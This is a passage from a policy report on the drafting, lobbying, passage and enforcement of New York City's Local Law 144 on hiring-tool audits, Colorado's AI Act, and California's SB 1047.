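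At least one vendor, Pymetrics, lobbied for the bill. It sold short computer games that it said measured traits such as attention and risk tolerance, and employers used the results to choose candidates. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, called the technology "incredibly positive" but said it could do harm without more transparency, according to Allwork.Space. She may well have believed this, but the bill also suited her company. Pymetrics already tested its models for gaps between groups and had paid for an audit by researchers at Northeastern University, so a mandatory audit would have cost it little and its less careful rivals more. HireVue, which sells video interview software, also said it welcomed the legislation.

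Civil-rights and digital-rights groups were much less keen. In November 2020 twelve of them, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the National Employment Law Project and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), thanked Cumbo for taking up the subject but told her they couldn't support the bill. In their letter, S.T.O.P.'s *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), they pointed out that a vendor could audit itself and that the bill didn't penalize anyone for selling or using a tool that had failed its audit. They also wanted a private right of action, without which they feared the law would be "little more than a dead letter".

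The New York Civil Liberties Union also signed the letter, and it opposed the bill outright in its testimony. It argued that the bill would "give cover to vendors to continue to sell discriminatory systems" (NYCLU, 2020). A vendor can use an audit certificate to reassure customers, and an employer can show it to a judge, whether or not the audit tested anything important. S.T.O.P.'s director likewise warned the Council of "dire unintended consequences" (Cahn, 2020).

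In February 2021, twenty organizations sent the Council another letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), asking it to protect disabled applicants. By April, some labor and civil-society groups had given up on audits and, in another letter, S.T.O.P.'s *Intro 1894-2020* (2021), called for a complete moratorium on the tools.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, was among the academics who worked on the bill. She testified in 2020 and later told the city that she had taken part in the deliberations that led to the law (Stoyanovich, 2023). The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents background-check companies, filed a letter of opposition for the November hearing (CDIA, 2020). Supporters at the hearing outnumbered opponents by a wide margin, according to CDIA's later account. That count can mislead, because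 a group that wanted a much stronger law could have been counted as either a supporter or an opponent.

### What changed, and how quickly it passed

The Council rewrote the bill before passing it.

| | Introduced, February 2020 | Passed, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Vendors, before selling a tool | Employers and employment agencies, before using one |
| Who does the audit | Anyone, including the vendor | An independent auditor |
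| Decisions covered | Hiring and any other term of employment | Screening for hiring and promotion |
| Publication | None | Summary on the employer's website |
| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days | At least 10 business days before use, to city residents |

The critics won an independent auditor, public results, and a clause preserving candidates' rights under other laws. They didn't get the right to sue under this law, a penalty for using a biased tool, or the broader definition of a tool they had asked for. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability or age.

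Vendors probably gained the most, because the Council dropped the ban on selling unaudited tools and moved the duty from developers to deployers. The final text places all its requirements on employers and employment agencies, which would have to get information about how the tools work from the vendor. When the bill passed, however, O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that it would force the tools' makers to disclose more of this information.

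The committee and the full Council both passed the amended bill on November 10, 2021. The committee had taken testimony on the original version a year earlier. Council members normally have a week to read a final text, but Mayor Bill de Blasio had signed a message of necessity the day before, which removed the wait and raised the required majority to two-thirds. The vote was 4–1 in committee and 38–4 on the floor, where two Republicans and two Democrats voted no, according to the New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting* (2021). The Council probably hurried because unfinished bills lapse when its term ends, and this term had seven weeks left.

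In the same minutes, the Council's finance staff predicted that the law would bring in no fines, because they expected every employer to comply, and would require no extra spending, because the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could enforce it with existing staff. Their summary still described the ban on sales that the Council had dropped.

De Blasio's office had said he supported the bill, but he didn't sign it. The city clerk's certificate in the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) shows that he returned it on December 13 and that it became law because he hadn't vetoed it within 30 days. The certificate doesn't include a reason for his not signing.

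### The impact ratio

The main figure in a published audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, men score 1.0 and women score 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

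Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a test known as the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8 in this example, 40 women would have had to pass. Local Law 144 doesn't require a minimum ratio, so the employer can post 0.6 on its website and keep using the software.

Other laws still apply, and a rejected woman could use the 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination suit. An employer with a poor result therefore has a reason to fix or drop the tool, as the law's supporters hoped. The employer also has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its software, because then it has nothing to post.

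Many tools score candidates instead of passing or failing them. For these tools, the city's first draft of the rules compared the groups' average scores. The revised draft and the final rule compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither method reliably detects bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing, but a hypothetical example is enough to check the argument. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11.

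The figure may also describe other companies' applicants, because an employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many users of a tool. To do so, the employer must have contributed its own data or never have used the tool before. The twelve groups had warned in 2020 that auditors couldn't measure bias without looking at the applicants for a particular job.

### How the rules narrowed the law

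The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. DCWP's interpretation of that phrase probably mattered more than anything in the Council's text, because most hiring software gives recruiters a score or ranking and leaves the final choice to them.

The final rules, reprinted with the law in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer needs an audit if a score counts for 40 percent of a decision and two interviews count for 30 percent each, but not if the score and one interview count for half each. Few recruiters assign exact weights, so an employer can often describe its process in a way that keeps it outside the law.

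Employers and vendors had argued that a broad definition would cover everyday office software. This is a fair worry, since even a simple keyword filter helps a recruiter decide. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Workday, also objected to the independent audits, saying the auditing business was too new to make them feasible. City officials said they had narrowed the law to make it focused and enforceable.

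It's hard to show how much of this was due to lobbyists, because the narrow definition was already in DCWP's first draft, before any public hearing on the rules. After the first hearing, the department narrowed it further by excluding tools that only modify a human's conclusion. In the final version, it made a small concession to the other side by somewhat broadening the description of the software covered.

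Civil-liberties groups argued for stronger protections in the same proceedings and mostly lost. The NYCLU's Schwarz, in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, urged the department to strengthen its proposed rules and wrote that the law "falls far short" of protecting candidates. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* treated the right to request an alternative process as one the law gave applicants. The final rules let candidates request one but don't require employers to provide it.

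*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also didn't specify whether an audit should examine only the software or the whole hiring process around it, or what evidence the auditor should collect. Two honest auditors could therefore report different results for the same employer.

The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but DCWP was still rewriting the rules. It published a first draft in September 2022 and a second in December, with hearings in November and January, according to CIO Dive. The department put off enforcement until mid-April and then, when it published the final rules, until July 5, 2023.

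### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society, and Consumer Reports. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for an audit report and a notice telling applicants about the software. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another low count, 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

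These figures are consistent with widespread violations but don't prove them. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may use software that falls outside the city's definition, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to report that decision. Wright and colleagues named this problem "null compliance". Students may also have missed some postings, although an audit that a college student can't find is of little use to an applicant.

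The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits in the study showed impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools treat groups roughly equally, or that employers with bad ratios did not publish their audits.

Pymetrics, the start-up that had lobbied for the law, later became part of Harver, a larger hiring-software company. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* reports that the auditor, BABL AI, found nearly equal chances of advancing for men and women and for different racial and ethnic groups. Harver tells readers that the requirements ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased". The audit result may be accurate, but even exactly equal rates couldn't support a claim that broad, since a test can pass men and women equally often and still be unfair to disabled applicants or have nothing to do with the job. The NYCLU had predicted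 in 2020 that audits would be used this way.

### What the state's auditors found

New York State's elected comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These cases are only potential because the state's auditors, like the students, had trouble finding out what software a company uses and how. Still, differences between employers can't explain the gap, since both teams reviewed the same companies.

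Auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had relied mostly on complaints and received only two in two years. The city's 311 operators misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls complaining about hiring software.

Better phone lines would help only a little, because an applicant normally learns about the software from the employer's notice. An employer that skips both the audit and the notice is therefore unlikely to attract a complaint. In a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DiNapoli's office similarly said that DCWP had particular trouble finding violations where employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI.

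The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,500, plus penalties for any missing notices. But only the city can seek these penalties, and the Council had given it no money to do so.

### The city in 2026

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission after Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale's November warning to clients, described more funding, more staff and more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. This is the most important change for Local Law 144 so far, because more investigators will be able to demand documents from employers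 that have posted nothing, which students and job applicants can't do. But they will still have to apply a definition that lets many employers say the law doesn't cover them.

Efforts to expand the law have gone more slowly. Two bills in the state legislature in 2024 would have required broader audits and more detailed notices than the city does (Bloomberg Law, *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law*, 2024), but neither passed that year. In December 2025 a City Council committee approved a bill ordering a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (TLDRGov, *Committee on Civil Service and Labor*, 2025).

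The Council held a hearing on a much larger set of AI bills on October 5, 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described the city as moving from warnings about AI toward a concrete strategy for workers and consumers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), that the definitions would cover routine business software and that the state's new RAISE Act on frontier models might make the city's bills unnecessary. The Chamber also wanted the city to settle its standards before enforcing them, and it complained that the bills combined civil penalties with private rights of action and whistleblower bounties. Local Law 144 has no bounties and no clear private right of action, so a case under it has to start with the department.

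## How Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act. It was much broader than the law New York City had passed two and a half years earlier, which regulated a single use of AI and left employers to decide whether it covered them. The Colorado law applied to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care, legal services and government services. It put duties on both the companies that build the software and the organizations that use it. No other state had passed a law like it. The bill went from introduction to final passage in 28 days. Legislators later delayed the law and replaced it in May 2026.

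### What the Act required

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in them. It required their developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment because of race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait, or an unlawful difference in results, whether or not anyone intended it.

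A company that sold a large landlord software for scoring rental applicants, for example, would have had to tell the landlord about the software's known risks and supply the documents needed for an impact assessment. It would also have had to publish a summary of how it manages the risk of discrimination. If it learned that the software had probably discriminated against someone, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other customers.

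Under the act, a landlord that used AI software to screen applicants would have needed a risk-management program, an impact assessment and a yearly review. It would have had to tell applicants that it was using the software. Rejected applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped much of the paperwork under certain conditions.

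Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a company had followed all the Act's steps, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company also had a defense if it followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk and acted to find and correct its own violations. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks and credit unions whose regulators had comparable rules.

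### A text shared with Connecticut

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, sponsored the bill. IAPP reported that he told colleagues in April he had been working with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on legislation that other states could also pass. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the bill to a bipartisan group of about 30 state legislators organized by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose corporate members include large technology companies.

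The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that industry had shaped the text far more than consumers or workers had. Connecticut had set up an AI working group in 2023 with four representatives of AI companies and their trade groups, and none from unions or civil-rights organizations. CDT also said that key parts of the first three sections of Colorado's bill matched a model bill from Workday almost word for word. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen applicants, so, like Pymetrics in New York, it may have preferred rules it could easily meet.

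CDT wanted a stronger bill and had a reason to stress Workday's role. But witnesses with other interests also described text shared between the Colorado and Connecticut bills. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a small Colorado AI company called Thumper AI, opposed the bill and called it a copy of Connecticut's. BSA (2024), Workday's trade group, urged Colorado to stay aligned with the Connecticut bill.

### Twenty-eight days

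Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, without a House sponsor and long after the usual filing deadline. The Judiciary Committee heard it on April 24 and passed it 3–2. The full Senate passed it 23–11 on May 3. A House committee took it up the next evening, a Saturday, and approved it 7–4 after less than two hours. On May 8, the last day of the session, the House passed it 41–22. The Senate then accepted the House's changes 35–0 and passed the final version 28–7.

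Democrats cast 39 of the 41 yes votes in the House, and six other Democrats voted no, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). Democrats held 23 of the Senate's 35 seats, so at least five Republican senators must have voted for the final version.

Legislators adopted nine amendments in the last two weeks. Two of them, the *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) of April 24 and Rodriguez's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) of May 2, replaced the entire text, so comments prepared on the April 10 version were soon out of date. The table compares the introduced *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with the signed act.

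| | Introduced, April 10 | Signed, May 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | Developers must document training and design, and summarize the training data | No special duties |
| AI-made images, text and video | Developers must mark them, deployers must disclose them | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
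| Software covered | A "key factor" in a human's decision | Helps make the decision and could change the result |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Software "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment | Use of the software "results in" unlawful treatment |
| Rights of a rejected person | None after the decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys, with 60 days to cure in the first year | Attorney general alone, no cure period |

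Developers gained most from these changes. Rodriguez removed the section on general-purpose models after objections from BSA and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics and technology companies. The bill kept the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, although both groups had also opposed it. The new definition of discrimination changed companies' duties only modestly. They still had to guard against foreseeable risks, but a prosecutor would now have to define the risk as one of actual unlawful treatment.

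### One registered supporter

Colorado's lobbying register, as republished in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the date on which each lobbyist declared a position.

| Client | Registered position |
|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Supporting from May 1 |
| Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation | Opposing from April 12, amending from May 4, monitoring from May 6 |
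| AFT Colorado, a teachers' union | Opposing from April 13, amending from May 6 |
| Teamsters Local 455 | Opposing from April 12, monitoring from May 8 |
| ACLU of Colorado | Amending |
| Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, TechNet | Amending |
| Amazon, Meta | Amending or monitoring, depending on the lobbyist |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Amending, after one lobbyist began by monitoring |
| Denver Metro, South Metro Denver and Westminster chambers | Opposing, though Westminster began by monitoring |
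| Consumer Technology Association | Opposing from April 23 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposing from May 7 |
| CCIA | Opposing from May 24 |

Consumer Reports was the only client to register in support, and it did so a week before final passage. Only one of the 17 House hearing witnesses listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) supported the bill. Four opposed it, eleven wanted amendments, including the governor's own technology office, and the attorney general's office was neutral.

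Most clients in the register aren't in the business of building AI. They include hospitals, banks, insurers, cable companies, two airlines and a landscapers' association, which were deployers or feared they would be. Between May 5 and May 7, State Farm, Cigna and the American Council of Life Insurers all changed their position from amending to monitoring. The Act's exemption for insurers probably explains this better than a change in their views on AI, although Tesla, which isn't an insurer in the same sense, made the same move at the same time.

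The lobbying register is a rough guide to who tried to influence the bill and what they wanted. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies had one lobbyist who opposed the bill and another who sought amendments. CDT, BSA and Workday don't appear in the register, but two of them sent the committee detailed testimony, and the third may have supplied some of the bill's wording.

### Why the unions objected

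Organized labor initially opposed the bill, even though it was meant to protect job applicants. On May 4, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO and Alejandra Beatty, who spoke for the Boulder Area Labor Council and the Alphabet Workers Union, testified against it. The hearing summary doesn't record their reasons.

CDT's testimony is probably the best guide, since CDT argued for workers as well as consumers and asked senators to consider labor groups' recommendations. CDT mainly objected to the "substantial factor" test, under which the bill covered software only if it was a key factor in a decision. A vendor could say in its marketing that its tool wasn't designed to be a key factor, and an employer could have a manager rubber-stamp the tool's score. Applicants would never learn about the software, so they couldn't challenge either company's account. CDT pointed to New York, where a similar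 definition had produced few audits.

It also feared that "reasonable care" would become a weaker standard than existing civil-rights law and let companies claim protection because they had done the paperwork. It wanted independent impact assessments, bigger penalties and a private right of action.

The final Act met some of these demands. It covered software that could change the outcome of a decision, which is close to the definition CDT had proposed. It dropped two exemptions, one for tools that do preparatory work and one for tools that improve on work a human has finished. Cerkovnik, who disagreed with CDT on nearly everything else, had warned that companies could use these exemptions to escape the law by splitting a decision into steps. The Act also gave people the rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal. But it had no private right of action, and companies could still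 assess themselves.

Two full rewrites of the bill did not end the AFL-CIO's opposition. It dropped its formal opposition on May 4, the day a House committee adopted two amendments, and was only monitoring the bill by May 6, the day before the House amended it on the floor. It was therefore probably responding to the committee's amendments or to promises about floor amendments, though the dates don't identify a specific clause. It may also have seen that the bill would pass and that its sponsor ran the Senate's calendar. The Teamsters opposed the bill until the day before the final vote, and the state legislative board of the locomotive engineers' union never changed its position.

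The coalition that later defended the Act formed mostly after it passed. No union registered in support before passage, but labor backed the law soon afterward. Forseth praised it in a press release from one of the House sponsors, Manny Rutinel (Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*). In December 2024 the AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado and the Teamsters local signed a joint letter with CDT, Consumer Reports and the ACLU of Colorado, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). The same groups' *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* slides list the broad definition of covered systems first among the things they liked.

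### Why it got through the legislature

The effects of Rodriguez's rank and the bill's speed on its passage are hard to separate. A bill filed in April normally dies because opponents need to delay it only a few days, and the Senate did postpone its floor debate three times. As majority leader, Rodriguez was in a better position than anyone to make sure that the debate still happened. The late date then worked in his favor. CDT had asked the committee to take its time, and Cerkovnik had asked it to wait a year. With the session about to end, critics on either side could hope for an amendment but had little time to build a campaign.

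The larger companies could also accept the text. BSA praised it for leaving enforcement to the attorney general and ruling out private lawsuits. Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told IAPP that the lack of private lawsuits put the law on the less strict side. Business groups such as the Colorado Chamber and TechNet worked to narrow the year's technology bills instead of stopping them, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis signs final bills in substantial portfolio of technology regulations* (2024). The Chamber backs this news site, so it may overstate the Chamber's restraint, but the register supports its account.

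Still, business as a whole didn't see the Act as friendly. A week after the signing, a group of trade associations told the governor that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" (AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024)). Both accounts can be true, because the final text suited software developers better than their customers. It no longer included the section developers disliked most, but their customers still had to write the assessments, send the notices and hear the appeals.

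The companies and investors who later fought state AI laws hardest were mostly absent in 2024. The register lists no venture capital firm, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The U.S. Chamber registered its opposition one day before the final vote, and CCIA did so a week after the governor had signed. Cerkovnik warned that the original bill would in effect ban open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, but he spoke for only one small local start-up. In 2026 Rodriguez blamed the law's replacement on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent (News From The States, 2026). He faced no comparable spending in 2024. An earlier campaign might not have beaten Rodriguez, the majority leader, in his own chamber, but it would have given the governor more to consider before signing.

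### Signed "with reservations"

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, took no public position and made no veto threat while the bill was moving. This may have mattered more than anything legislators did. According to MultiState, a veto threat effectively killed Connecticut's similar bill the day before Colorado's passed. The Consumer Technology Association and some companies asked Polis to veto the Colorado bill, and the legislature couldn't have overridden him because it had adjourned.

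Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17 and told legislators in a letter that he did so "with reservations". He hoped that the law "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level". He also asked industry and others to help "fine tune" it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He would have preferred a federal law to different rules in every state.

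Governor Jared Polis's most specific objection was to the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. He wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to reconsider. He overstated the difference, since federal employment law has covered unintentional discrimination for decades. But employers have to worry about that law mainly when someone sues, while Colorado's Act would have required them to look for discrimination in advance.

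The delayed start made it easier for Polis to sign a law he disliked. Moving the date from July 2025 to February 2026 gave opponents all of the 2025 session and the first weeks of the 2026 session to change the law. After technology companies complained that the process was rushed, legislators also passed a separate bill creating a task force to review the law and propose changes, which the governor appreciated, his spokesperson told IAPP.

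Michael Richards, one of the U.S. Chamber's two registered lobbyists on the bill, wrote that Polis's signing statement "sounded more like a veto" (Richards 2024). The trade associations began their May 24 letter by thanking Polis for his concerns.

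## California's SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

While Colorado's legislators were rushing through a law on decisions about jobs, loans and housing, California's were debating SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required companies that train the most powerful AI models to guard against the models being used in mass-casualty weapons or huge cyberattacks. Both chambers passed it by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

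Opponents had much more time than in Colorado. Wiener said in June that he had published an outline the previous September to draw out criticism, but that heavy feedback had begun only about two months before he spoke, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He introduced the bill in February, nearly seven months before the final vote. Venture capital firms and AI companies that had stayed out of the Colorado fight used those months to oppose the bill.

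### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. The bill would therefore have applied to few or no models at first, but its supporters expected companies to train covered models soon.

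SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; crimes that a model commits on its own and that cause harm on the same scale; and comparably grave threats to public safety.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan describing the tests it would run and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to check whether the model could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Afterwards, it would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, declare its compliance every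 year, and hire an outside auditor.

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The state would also have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

SB 1047 would have let employees report violations to the attorney general and barred their employers from punishing them for it. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly asked for stronger protections like these, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction and that the people building it were best placed to guard against that.

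Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill. In the June version, penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with a development cost of $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

Wiener called all this "light touch". He told the Assembly committee that he had refused calls to require a government license, to make companies liable even when they had acted reasonably, and to let injured people sue. He also said the bill's liability was much narrower than existing law, under which anyone harmed by a model can already try to sue its maker. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop those other lawsuits. Wiener said it would not, so the bill would have added to companies' existing liability. He also said the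 attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but according to the committee staff's summary of the June text, that limit applied to court orders and damages, not to the civil penalties.

### The amendments of June and August

The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April had no $100 million floor. It also let a developer avoid most of its duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, called such a certification "effectively impossible". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that a company would have to know what a model could do before training it, which it could learn only by training it. This was an exaggeration, because a company that couldn't certify could still train its model if it took the bill's precautions. But it was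 odd to ask developers to certify a model that didn't exist yet.

Wiener had added the $100 million floor by early June. On June 18 the Assembly privacy committee, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, rewrote much of the rest. It deleted the certification CalChamber had complained about, but every covered model now carried the full set of duties, which CalChamber probably did not want. The committee also required outside audits starting in 2028 and limited the shutdown duty for developers of open models to copies they control. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million floor. CalChamber's witness thanked the committee for a clearer bill but said the changes did very little to address her members' main concerns.

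The larger concessions came in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which put the bill on its suspense file in early August and released it with amendments on August 15. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but the AI developer Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, described them in much the same way.

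On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Appropriations chair, Buffy Wicks, that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised its support only if legislators made all the changes on a long list. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which safety practices work, so the state should require companies to publish a safety plan, let them decide what goes in it, and hold them liable if a bad plan led to a catastrophe.

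| Anthropic's request in July | Result on August 15 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main powers moved to an existing agency |
| Before any harm occurs, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| Weigh the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
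| Remove the reference to perjury | Removed |
| Remove the rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Removed |
| Set a cost threshold for fine-tuning, at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost | Set at $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Narrowed only for contractors |

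The amended bill placed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), which helped small firms that build on open models. It also required "reasonable care" against disaster, the usual test in negligence cases, instead of "reasonable assurance". The loss of the pricing rule hurt another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, which had argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use their control of cloud computing to favor some start-ups over others.

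Some changes made the bill stricter. Companies would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, whereas earlier versions required them to file these with the state. Mandatory audits would also have started earlier, in January 2026.

On August 21 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent Newsom a letter that later accounts often count as an endorsement. He wrote that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He also listed the parts that still worried the company, and he never asked Newsom to sign. When Anthropic endorsed a successor bill a year later, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

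No large opponent softened its position even that much. A week after the amendments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The votes show that opposition grew as the bill became milder. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* lists the earlier votes, and FastDemocracy lists the later ones.

| 2024 | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate | 32 | 1 |
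| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, which probably reflects a member switching votes after the roll call.

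### Who supported it and who opposed it

SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research group that worries about human extinction, and Encode Justice, a youth organization that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in San Jose. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no particular interest in extinction, wanted the bill's computing cluster, CalCompute. When the Senate passed the bill, the group mentioned the cluster in the subtitle of its press release (Economic Security California Action, 2024). According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone struck a deal that combined the group's goals with those of the AI safety groups. The blog's author belongs to the safety movement and relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, so the account is more reliable on that side's thinking than on its opponents' motives.

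About 40 organizations had registered support for the bill by June, nearly all of them AI safety groups, student clubs and small technology companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI, backed it early. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed it in August. On September 9 at least 113 current and former employees of AI laboratories asked Newsom to sign it, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also wrote to him.

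The opposition, led by CalChamber, grew from nine trade associations in April to nineteen by June, plus two that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Some of these groups, such as the California Land Title Association and a trade group for suppliers of roadwork barricades, had no obvious stake in frontier models and probably joined because CalChamber asked.

Google, Meta and OpenAI were not on the June list. Their trade associations spoke for them until the summer, when the companies raised concerns in letters to Wiener, according to PYMNTS. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him the bill would hinder investment and put arbitrary obstacles in front of a competitive industry. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, also opposed it, as did Ron Conway, an early investor in Google and one of Newsom's closest allies.

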